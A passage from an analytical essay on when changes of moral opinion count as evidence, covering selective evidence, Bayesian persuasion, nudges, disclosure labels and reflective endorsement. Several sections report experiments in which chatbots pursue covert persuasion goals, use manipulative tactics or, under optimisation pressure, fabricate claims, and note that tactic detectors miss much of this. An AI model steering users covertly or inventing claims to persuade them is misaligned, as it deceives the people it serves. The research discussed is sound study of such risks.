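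Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, criticises the kind of distrust behind such silence. In one example, a professor called David meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who intends to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready for a lecture, but decides that she is too irrational to weigh it and says nothing. Galley argues that this is paternalistic, and that David should have attributed her view to a mistake in reasoning rather than an inability to reason. The same criticism applies to Anna, who trusts Bob with only the convenient half of what she knows.

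Like the blind follower's agreement with the guru, Bob's change of mind adds little evidence for an outsider who already knows what Anna thinks. Breakey also observes that Bob may drop his belief once he learns the missing facts. This suggests checking any moral change by telling the converts what their persuaders left out and seeing how many keep their new view.

### Five true statements out of twenty

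A simple model shows how far selection alone can move someone. Suppose that twenty independent, equally weighty considerations bear on whether farming animals is wrong. Each is twice as likely to support the new view if that view is right as if it is wrong, so learning that one supports the new view doubles the odds that it is right, and learning that one supports the old view halves them. Ten support the new view and ten the old. Anyone who hears all twenty will double the odds ten times, halve them ten times, and finish where they started.

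A newspaper columnist who wants to end animal farming has room for five considerations and picks five of the ten in favor. All five are true and are good reasons. A reader starts at even odds and doubles them for each consideration, without accounting for how the columnist chose them. The reader ends up at odds of 32 to 1, or 97% confidence.

A reader who knows the columnist's brief should consider how likely such a column was whether the new view is right or wrong. If it is right, each of the twenty considerations has a two-in-three chance of supporting it, and the columnist is almost certain to find at least five that do. If it is wrong, each has a one-in-three chance, but the probability of finding at least five is still about 85%. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 1 / 0.85, or 1.18, and the reader's confidence in the new view should rise from 50% to 54%.

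The same five statements can justify very different conclusions, depending on how they reached the reader:

| Why the reader heard these five | Odds on the new view | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone drew five of the twenty at random, and all five supported it | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| A columnist with room for five looked for support | 1.18 to 1 | 54% |
| An advocate with unlimited time named all the support there was, and stopped at five | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |

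The naive reader treats the column as a random draw. With ten considerations on each side, five drawn at random would all support the new view only about once in 62 tries. In the bottom row, the reader can infer that the other fifteen considerations support the old view.

The model is adapted from an example in Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), where someone flips a biased coin ten times and reports only that three particular flips came up heads. What a listener should conclude depends on the rule the speaker used to choose what to report. In a reply to a reader, Yudkowsky adds that confidence should keep rising while an advocate is still producing new points and fall sharply when the advocate has finished. The model gives the same result. A listener who has heard ten supporting considerations from the advocate with unlimited time, and thinks more may follow, should put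 the odds at about 10 to 1. If the advocate then stops, the odds should drop back to even, because the listener now knows that the remaining ten support the other side.

Unlike coin flips, moral considerations differ in weight and overlap, so five arguments that all rest on the pain of pigs may be worth little more than one. A listener who counts them separately will give them too much weight, even if nobody has cherry-picked them. The quality of the arguments matters too. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that a run of bad arguments is a warning even before the speaker finishes, since people usually lead with their best.

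Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as selected. People who know a debate well have no reason to think that a one-sided speech leaves out anything new to them, and an awkward fact is still evidence whoever brings it up. In the model, a reader who already knew all twenty considerations would learn nothing from the column and should stay at even odds. So an observer should give more weight to converts who already knew the case for farming than to converts who had never thought about the subject. Requiring persuaders to say only true things, as some experimenters have done with AI systems, does not stop them from selecting which true things to say.

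### How a prosecutor can persuade a perfectly rational judge

The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that selection can work even on a listener who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the speaker is doing. In their example, a judge believes there is a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty. She cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts. He must by law report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

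If thirty of a hundred such defendants are guilty, the judge acquits everybody when there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty thirty when the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all thirty guilty defendants and thirty of the seventy innocent ones. Half of the sixty incriminated defendants are then guilty, so the judge puts each one's probability of guilt at 0.5, which is just enough to convict. She convicts all sixty, even though she knows that seventy of the hundred are innocent.

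The judge has made no mistake, because rational updating requires only that her probabilities after the investigation average out to the one she started with, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor can't change this average, but he can choose how the probabilities are distributed around it. His investigation shows that forty defendants are innocent and leaves just enough suspicion on the other sixty for the judge to convict them. She gets seventy verdicts right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence he chose.

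A stricter judge reduces the prosecutor's advantage but does not remove it. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, the prosecutor could still incriminate just over three innocent people in every hundred defendants, and the conviction rate would be about 33%, still above 30%. Robertson finds that the prosecutor gains even when the judge cares a great deal about avoiding wrongful convictions, as long as he does not underestimate how much she cares.

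Moral campaigns can work the same way, because somebody has to decide which facts to look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of smoking and can limit how precise the results will be. Suppose a campaign against animal farming chooses which studies of animal minds to fund and publishes every result. The public is initially 30% confident that farming animals is wrong and will accept that view at 50%. If the campaign can design its research as cleverly as the prosecutor did, the public will always accept the view if it is true, and will accept it three times in seven if it is false.

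The public's change of mind is still evidence in this case. Its likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3, not far below the 3 assumed earlier for open argument, so an observer who also began at 30% should move to 50%. But although the public's rationality limits what the campaign can achieve, the public still accepts the view twice as often as it would if it had complete evidence, and half of its conversions are mistakes.

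The model requires the prosecutor to report everything he finds, but Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, against a rational judge, he could do no better under any rules that let him conceal results or lie. Dishonesty is more rewarding when listeners are less careful. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had AI prosecutors argue historical cases from fixed sets of evidence. Training the prosecutors only to shift an AI juror's belief more than quadrupled the number of claims they made up.

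### Rival advocates and suspicious listeners

The usual reply is that selection doesn't matter much if the other side can select too. If a farmers' union answers the columnist with five considerations of its own, the reader doubles the odds five times, halves them five times, and returns to even odds, which is what all twenty considerations would have justified. Adversarial courts rely on the same idea. Neither side tries to be fair, but someone has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence.

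This remedy works only if the two sides are roughly equal. If the campaigners can present all ten of their considerations and the union only five, the reader is back at 32 to 1. Organised debates can impose equal time, but a chatbot's opponents won't know what it said in a private conversation. Rivals may also share an interest in leaving something out. In a dispute between factory farms and free-range farms over which treats hens better, neither is likely to suggest giving up eggs. Adding a speaker doesn't always bring out more information either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* studies games with several senders and games in which the listener has outside information, and finds that senders reveal more in some settings and less in others.

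Listeners could instead protect themselves by being suspicious when a speaker leaves something out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed speakers who must tell the truth but needn't tell all of it. If every egg farm had a certified welfare score from one to ten and could choose whether to display it, farms that scored ten would do so. Shoppers would then know that a farm that displayed no score had scored nine at most, so farms that scored nine would have a reason to display theirs too, and so on down the scale. In the end only the worst farms would hide their scores, and shoppers would know this.

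People don't seem to be suspicious enough for this to work reliably. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple version of this game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback. Shoppers may eventually get such feedback, but people who change their moral views rarely do, because nobody tells them afterwards which view was right.

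In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) found a similar weakness. Some participants read the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute, while others, called jurors, read both. All of them predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Those who had read one side leaned towards it, and were more confident but generally less accurate than those who had read both. They did not allow enough for the missing arguments, though it was obvious that some were missing. A public that has heard one side of a moral question may therefore be surer of its new view than a public that has heard both, so strong conviction is a poor sign that the first criterion has been met.

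The egg shoppers also have the advantage of knowing that every farm has a score. Bob doesn't know that the facts about fetal development exist, so Anna's silence tells him nothing. He could ask her whether she has left out anything he would want to know. She would then have to tell him, lie, or visibly dodge the question, all of which would be riskier for her than not raising the subject. Asking Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor the same question would be useless, because he has already told the judge everything he knows. The judge lacks the result of a better investigation, which he chose not to carry out. She can get it only if somebody else has the power and the money to investigate.

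## Do openness and the avoidance of bias mark out sound changes?

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge knew what the prosecutor wanted and how he had designed his investigation, yet the prosecutor still won twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would have given him. So even complete openness doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. Transparency, the second process criterion, depends only on the weaker claim that people who know who is influencing them, and how, are better at telling right views from wrong ones than people who don't.

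Suppose an operator wants people to give up pork and has a chatbot tell them about a sow called Daisy, because one named animal moves people more than statistics about millions. The operator could disclose any of four things: that a machine is talking, that the aim is to turn people against pork, that Daisy's story is meant to persuade them, and why such stories work. A label reading "AI-generated" covers only the first. On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, an operator who disclosed all four would presumably not be manipulating anyone. Under the process test, disclosure matters only if it helps people to judge.

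### What labels and warnings do

The oldest experiments concern nudges, which steer people towards an option by changing how it is presented, without removing the alternatives. Kroese and colleagues (2016) compared three snack shops at Dutch railway stations. One moved its healthy snacks to the till, one did the same and put up a sign explaining why, and one changed nothing. Douglas reports in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* that the nudge worked equally well with and without the explanation. Only 3 of 91 people exposed to the nudge could identify it afterwards. The comparison is rough because it involved only three shops, but Douglas cites similar results from two other teams.

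Labels that disclose a message's source seem to have just as little effect. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

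Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler influence in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about questions such as the death penalty while an assistant suggested sentence endings that always favoured one side. Their attitudes shifted towards that side, and many didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not undo it.

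A recent experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had a very different result. In it, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday matters. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, 238 of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags under its replies naming the kind of pressure it was applying. They could click on a reply to highlight the manipulative phrase and read how the tactic might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve. On a 100-point scale, participants given these disclosures moved an average of 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for the 250 who weren't.

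These disclosures covered the aim, the method and why the method works, and users saw them during the conversation. That may be why they succeeded where a label or a general warning failed. But Smith and colleagues tested these features together, so nobody knows which were responsible. They also didn't have to detect the tactics, because they had instructed the chatbot to plan its tactic before each reply and showed users that plan, which a real manipulator is unlikely to reveal.

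This result is also hard to use in support of the transparency criterion because every hidden aim in the experiment was harmful, so moving less was always an improvement. People who saw the disclosures might have judged the advice more carefully, or they might have stopped believing anything the chatbot told them. They did rate it as less ethical, less reliable and even less capable. The earlier persuader succeeds nine times out of ten whether the view is right or wrong. If a warning cuts the success rate to three in ten for both, the likelihood ratio is still 1. If it cuts the rate to three in ten for wrong views only, the ratio rises to 3, which is as good as the open argument about farming. Only an experiment that gave the same warning about good and bad advice could show which of these happens.

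The transcripts offer weak evidence that some people were using their judgement. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages that participants sent in the conversations with disclosures. People disputed the substance of the advice in 28% of these messages, for instance by questioning its logic or asking for sources. Fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% showed no resistance. But the researchers did not classify messages from people who saw no disclosures, and those people may have argued just as much.

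### If an influence survives disclosure, is it innocent?

Breakey's "sunlight test" checks whether an influence still works once it is announced. Anna's method fails because it stops working once Bob knows about it. But passing can mean opposite things, so the test does not reliably sort influences.

Someone who still favours paying student athletes after learning that a machine wrote the message may be reasoning well, because the argument that amateur rules leave poor students worse off is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. The writing assistant's influence seems more like an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal after people have measured them. People warned that its suggestions are biased still don't know how far their opinions have drifted, or what they would have written without help. Neither the label nor the warning changed people's minds, but the people who saw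 the label may have had little to correct.

Much depends on whether people were weighing an argument or taking someone's word. If the message about student athletes also cites figures that readers can't check, it does matter who produced them, and readers who ignore the label are making a mistake. The same message can contain both an argument and claims that readers must take on trust, and an average shift in opinion doesn't show which of them moved people.

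An influence can also be legitimate even if it stops working once it is disclosed. Suppose a rancher accepts a sound argument against keeping pigs in crates, then changes his mind back when he learns that a vegan society wrote it. If he relied on the society for the facts, he has some reason to reconsider. But if he had checked every step himself, he is committing the genetic fallacy by rejecting the argument because of its source, and the disclosure has made his judgement worse. Transparency therefore tends to help people who depend on a speaker's honesty, but it can mislead people who are able to check the argument themselves.

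### When is a mental shortcut a fault?

The third process criterion requires that an influence not exploit biases. Applying it means deciding which habits of mind count as biases, and that is harder than it looks from the long lists in psychology textbooks. Copying neighbours, trusting experts and sticking with the default option are all shortcuts, but someone who did none of these would struggle to make everyday decisions.

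Most critics and many defenders of nudging agree that nudges bypass reasoning. Defenders often add that this is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway carriage so packed that everyone bumps into everyone. He uses the crush to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that hardly excuses his deliberate push.

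Levy (2019) offers a bolder defence in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, arguing that well-designed nudges give people reasons. People usually make an option the default or put it first because they think it is good, and others take this as an implicit recommendation. Following a recommendation is often sensible, especially for someone who is tired or knows little about the subject.

One of Levy's examples is a study of lung specialists. When the researchers described a patient's symptoms, 54% of the doctors said they would order a scan. When the researchers added that another doctor had already ordered one, 71% said they would let it go ahead. The researchers blamed an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that the other doctor's decision was evidence about whether the patient needed a scan.

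He also denies that slow, conscious reflection is always the better guide. In one experiment he cites, people who thought about their reasons predicted basketball results less accurately than people who relied on intuition. Careful reasoning can also lead someone badly astray on a moral question. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn finds the argument that he is wronging Jim's owner compelling, although he knows Jim is a human being with the same dignity as anyone else.

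Douglas doubts that people subject to nudges are really responding to recommendations. A woman who assumes that every till receipt she finds on the pavement was dropped there to recommend the shop may occasionally be right, but even then she hasn't recognised a recommendation, because she would have assumed the same of any receipt. Shoppers who grab whatever is at eye level may be in her position. If they were responding to the shopkeeper's advice, the nudge should work better when a sign makes the advice explicit, but in the railway shops it didn't. Levy could reply that people had already assumed the advice was there, so the sign added nothing. But people also favour candidates at the top of a ballot paper, where the order is usually alphabetical or drawn by lot and nobody is recommending anything. Levy accepts that the habit of treating position as a recommendation misfires in such cases.

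Even if Levy is right, agreement among a nudged public gives an observer little evidence that the shared view is correct. If ten doctors each sensibly let a colleague's scan go ahead, their agreement adds nothing to the colleague's opinion, just as the agreement of the followers in Goldman's example adds nothing to their guru's. Similarly, a council that makes vegetarian lunches the default in its schools might give each family a decent reason to think that eating meat is a little suspect, but if the families come to agree, an observer learns only what the council thinks.

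Another way to defend shortcuts is to judge them by how well they suit their surroundings. Douglas describes Andreas Schmidt's account, on which a way of deciding is rational in an environment to the extent that it reliably helps people achieve their ends there. On this account, placing healthy food where people will notice it can make them more rational, since most of them want to live long enough to see their grandchildren.

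Douglas objects that this would justify too much. In his example, the staff of a chilly prison canteen notice that the prisoners drink too little, so they spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air. The prisoners know about the spray and can see it, but have nowhere else to eat. Thirst is normally a reliable guide to when people need water, and the spray makes it more reliable. By Schmidt's standard, the spray makes the prisoners more rational, yet it seems an odd way to treat someone as a rational agent. Douglas thinks defenders of nudging must either accept such interventions more readily than most people do or explain how nudges differ.

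Schmidt's standard is also limited as a test of moral change, because it judges shortcuts by the ends people already have, and moral arguments often ask people to change their ends. For example, a habit of not thinking about what pigs feel serves a rancher well if he wants above all to keep his ranch.

Under the process test, a shortcut is a fault if it would have led people to the new view just as readily had the view been wrong. Copying the neighbours may be a good guide while they are thinking for themselves, but it becomes worthless once a shame campaign has frightened most of them into agreement, even though the copier's own thinking hasn't changed. So nobody can compile a list of bad shortcuts from psychology alone, without also knowing who arranged people's surroundings and why.

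Some influences might even improve people's judgement. Levy has defended "nudges to reason", which aim to make people more receptive to evidence. Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, nudging and post-truth politics*, argues that Levy fails to show that these nudges respect people's autonomy. Levy replies that they threaten autonomy only in certain uses and circumstances, if at all. One troubling use would be a campaign that made people receptive only to the evidence on its own side. It would select what they attend to, as the newspaper columnist did by choosing five true statements out of twenty.

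### Counting manipulative cues

Researchers who test AI systems can't investigate the circumstances of every conversation, so they tend to look for particular tactics. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (setting people against an out-group), making someone doubt the people and institutions around them, and making someone doubt their own perception.

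They then ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. About a third read a set of cards that favoured one option. The others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In every conversation, the model's covert goal was to win the person over to one side. For half of these people, the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative cues, and for the rest they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

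In the policy conversations, an automated judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of the model's responses when the model had instructions to use cues, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. If the cues were what changed people's minds, people who talked to the instructed model should have changed theirs much more often. The table shows the share of people who switched to the side the model promoted, among those who began on the other side.

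| Subject | Model told to use cues | Model with covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant. The same was true of people's willingness to sign a petition. About 40% agreed to sign after talking to either version, compared with 34% after reading the cards. A modest benefit from the cues could still have gone undetected. The instructions did make a difference on health, where the model that had them changed more minds than the other version, and on finance, where it did more to strengthen views that people already leaned towards. However, the automated judge examined only the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the extra cues explain these differences.

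The associations differed from cue to cue. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, so the first result doesn't show that these appeals backfire. Akbulut and colleagues also treated these comparisons as exploratory and didn't adjust for the number they made, so some of the associations could be due to chance.

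### Do the detected tactics explain the changes of mind?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, addressed the question more directly. They recorded 1,035 conversations in which people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign, and some were given a profile of the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The study is known as PUPPET, after its classification of manipulative tactics.

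The researchers then ran the transcripts through several existing tests for manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion, and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation with belief change was −0.02 for whether a conversation contained any unethical persuasion strategy, −0.02 for a test of manipulative language, and 0.04 for a test developed for courtroom manipulation. Only an overall rating of how persuasive the chatbot was had a statistically significant correlation, and it was weak, at 0.14.

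AI models that read a transcript and the person's initial rating could predict the change in belief moderately well, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Something in the conversations was therefore related to how far people moved, and the tests for tactics missed it. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) on financial and emotional decisions, in which a chatbot given only a hidden objective worked nearly as well as one also given explicit psychological strategies. One possible explanation is that chatbots persuade people through the amount of factual information they supply.

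Part of the explanation may be that the detectors are too unreliable to reveal a link between manipulation and belief change, even if one exists. The judge used by Akbulut and colleagues correctly labelled about 95% of clear examples, but only 57% of a set full of borderline ones. When two of the DISARM researchers separately labelled the tactics in 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. The PUPPET results therefore show that an observer who counted tactics with these tools would learn almost nothing about how much people had changed their minds, but they don't prove that manipulative tactics are harmless or ineffective.

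### What a list of forbidden tactics can catch

A checklist is still useful against some kinds of influence. If a campaign falsely tells parents that meat will poison their children, or invents a deadline for signing a pledge, someone who knows the facts can detect the deception without deciding whether farming animals is wrong. Campaigners can use such tricks as easily for a wrong view as for a right one, so an observer who finds them has good reason to discount the conversions they produced.

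Other items on the list are harder to apply to moral questions. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to guilt as making people feel that they have done something wrong or caused harm to others. Almost any successful argument against farming animals will make a farmer feel this way. If farming animals really is wrong, his guilt may be an accurate response to what he has learned, and a checker who rejected every appeal to guilt would reject much moral criticism. To forbid only undeserved guilt, the checker would first have to know whether farming animals is wrong, as with a test based on harm. The ban on casting doubt on other sources has a similar problem, because some sources deserve doubt. Someone who reveals that a meat company has hidden its own research is right to ask people to trust the company less.

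A checklist also misses whatever a persuader leaves out. The newspaper columnist used none of the eight cues, and forbidding them would not have stopped the model with only a covert goal from being one-sided. The judge found no cues in more than nine in ten of that model's responses on public policy, yet 46% of the people who began on the other side switched sides. Akbulut and colleagues had the model argue for a policy with some participants and against the same policy with others. Someone who read only one of those transcripts might find nothing to object to, and would have no way of knowing that the model also argued the opposite position.

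## Can people certify their own changes of mind on reflection?

Akbulut and colleagues could have shown each participant the model arguing for both sides, then asked whether they still held their new view. The fourth process criterion, endorsement on reflection, requires roughly this. The criterion is appealing because outsiders who count the tactics used on someone can easily misjudge what went on in that person's head, and the person seems better placed to say whether they were convinced or manipulated.

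The person judging the change is also the person who changed. Someone who learned from the shame campaign to find meat-eaters disgusting will probably be glad of the campaign, because she now judges it with that disgust. A rancher's son who grew up thinking that sympathy for animals is childish will be just as glad of his upbringing. In both cases, whatever produced the belief also produced the standards they use to judge it. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, since the arbitrary shifts in moral ratings that Teng and colleagues produced with a chatbot were still there two weeks later.

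### Wanting to be moved

Much of the later discussion starts from Harry Frankfurt's article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires about which desires to have. Frankfurt is most concerned with second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to move him. If the craving moves him instead, he acts on a will he does not want. Frankfurt calls a creature with no preference about which desire moves it a "wanton".

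By this standard, a farmer who sells her pigs out of guilt has endorsed what moved her if she is glad she acted on the guilt, but not if she thinks the guilt is silly. Frankfurt was writing about desires and actions, so applying his idea to moral beliefs stretches it a little, but the main objections apply to both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it means only acknowledging the desire as one's own, addicts can identify with their cravings. If it means approving of the desire, the standard is too strict, because people have many authentic traits they would rather not have. A more serious objection is that second-order judgements have no better claim to be authentic than first-order ones. Manipulation that distorted what someone wants may also have distorted what they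 think of wanting it, and a third-order judgement used to check the second would raise the same question.

Frankfurt accepted this. He later argued that if people identify with what moves them, how they came to do so makes no difference to their moral responsibility. That may be right about responsibility, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to learn about farming from opinion polls.

### Learning how it happened

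In 1991, John Christman proposed that someone is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they attended to the process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Nothing may inhibit their self-reflection at the time, and it must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, Christman asked whether people would feel alienated from a trait, and so repudiate it, once they understood how they had acquired it. This test is easier to pass than one that requires approval of the trait, since a shy man might wish he were bolder without feeling that his shyness is foreign to him.

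The encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describe such conditions as rather stringent, because endorsement does not count if the circumstances effectively prevent reflection. The conditions would probably rule out the cruder parts of the shame campaign. A mother who gave up meat because film-makers claimed it would poison her children is likely to change her mind when she learns that they made the claim up. But if she has since come to care about pigs, she may decide it was fortunate that they lied to her.

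Keeping a new view on reflection is evidence that a person wasn't tricked into it only if people who were tricked reject their new view more often than people who weren't. Suppose that, after hearing how they were persuaded, 90% of people persuaded by open argument keep their view, but only 30% of people who were tricked do. Keeping the view is then three times as likely after open argument as after a trick, which makes it useful evidence. But a clever trick might also make people despise anyone who has second thoughts. If that raised the 30% to 90%, asking people whether they still held the view would not help an observer tell who had been tricked.

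Alfred Mele built a case of this kind around Beth, a lecturer whose dean hires psychologists to brainwash her. The dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, a colleague who has put philosophy ahead of everything else after years of thinking about how to live. The psychologists work out what motivates Ann and give Beth the same values overnight, removing any that would compete with them. On reflection, Beth endorses her new values as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers. Mele concludes that the important difference between them is how they acquired their values. Ann formed hers using her own capacities to assess and revise them, whereas the psychologists bypassed Beth's capacities and left her with values she can't readily shed.

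Christman's test might not catch this. The old Beth would have been horrified by the dean's plan, but the new Beth might be grateful that he saved her from wasting so many weekends. Christman could say that the brainwashing must have damaged her ability to reflect, but Mele's story works just as well if she now reflects exactly as Ann does. An investigator would then have to examine what the psychologists did, because asking Beth wouldn't help.

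Mele's solution has difficulty accounting for ordinary upbringing. Small children learn not to kick the dog long before they can assess the reasons, and by the time they can, the lesson is hard to shed. If bypassing someone's judgement always disqualified the resulting values, it would disqualify much of what decent parents teach. Exempting children because they have little judgement to bypass would also exempt the rancher's son.

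### When power produces the agreement

Critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that began with the Frankfurt School, applies a similar question to whole societies. Raymond Geuss reconstructed it in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). Roughly, a belief is reflectively unacceptable to people if they would give it up on learning how they came to hold it, and above all on learning that they could have acquired it only under coercion. For example, tenants might believe that landlords are born to rule because their landlord runs the only school in the valley, where the children learn this. However comfortable the tenants are with the belief, it is reflectively acceptable only if they would keep it after seeing that they hold it only because the landlord kept every other opinion out of the valley.

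This is a prediction about what people would do, and critics of society tend to predict that people would agree with them. Geuss therefore insists that the people concerned must freely accept the criticism themselves. A theorist who treats every tenant's refusal as a further sign of the landlord's influence can never be proved wrong. On Geuss's account, Theodor Adorno and Jürgen Habermas also disagreed about where the standards for accepting or rejecting a belief come from. Adorno thought that they belong to particular societies at particular times, while Habermas thought that anyone who argues at all is committed to the ideal of uncoerced discussion. If Adorno was right, two societies could learn the same facts about a belief's origins and reasonably react differently.

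People can also give up a belief when they shouldn't. The rancher who dropped an argument because a vegan society had written it would fail Geuss's test, though the argument was sound.

Bernard Williams discussed Geuss's question in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), but elsewhere he stated a principle that does not depend on predicting anyone's reaction. People's acceptance of a justification for a coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. The principle leaves open whether the landlord ought to rule, but he can't use the tenants' agreement to support his claim. The school would have produced that agreement whether his rule was just or unjust, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

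Suppose a government bans animal farming, takes control of the schools and newspapers, and ten years later cites overwhelming public support for the ban. Under Williams's principle, we should discount that support, just as we should discount enthusiasm for farming in a country whose government had closed every vegetarian newspaper. Defenders of an old view often forget to ask how the public came to hold it.

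Williams saw that it is hard to say when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense. Most people learn long division in schools that governments make them attend, but nobody thinks this is a reason for adults to distrust it. Presumably this is because pupils can check the sums, and a country that taught the wrong method would soon have engineering problems, whereas moral lessons are rarely checked in such ways.

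### People who defended answers they had not given

Tests of endorsement assume that people who examine their own views can tell what they think and why. Psychologists at Lund University have tested this assumption using choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports a study of 160 people recruited while walking through a park. They rated their agreement with twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some participants rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper bearing some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing wording that reversed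 their meaning. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the slip had reversed.

In all, 69% of the participants accepted at least one reversal. Raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at catching the switch. Extreme answers were harder to reverse, but participants still accepted nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Hall and colleagues also see something encouraging in the results, because being able to argue the other side of a subject as complicated as the conflict between Israel and Hamas may be a sign of an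 open mind.

The researchers told those participants about the trick straight away. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) kept it secret for a week to test whether the effect lasts. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, a tablet showed each person four of their answers to political questions, after moving two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Some people only had to confirm the answers, while others also had to explain them. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers, then rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how many of these later ratings were on the opposite side from the person's original answer, with the first experiment's figure before the second's.

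| Original answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Not altered | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The first row overstates the trick's effect on firm convictions, because people were more likely to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, since the answers to alter were chosen at random. On a 100-point scale, the alteration moved people about 12 points towards the false answer within minutes, and the difference was still 5 to 7 points a week later.

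Giving reasons seemed to increase the shift in people's views. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who explained it moved about ten points further than those who only confirmed it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people talk themselves into the new view. That is plausible, but people asked to explain their answers also corrected more of the alterations, so the answers they did accept may have been unusual. Across all the altered answers, explaining had no statistically significant extra effect.

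Many participants would evidently have defended whichever answer the tablet displayed, although they thought they held their views for reasons, and an observer who overheard their explanations would have thought so too. Their endorsement therefore shows little more than what they took their opinion to be. The experiments don't show whether Christman's test would have worked, because the participants learned of the trick only after the last questionnaire. Some might have dropped their new opinions at once, and others might have said they had been coming round to them anyway.

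### Better conditions for reflection

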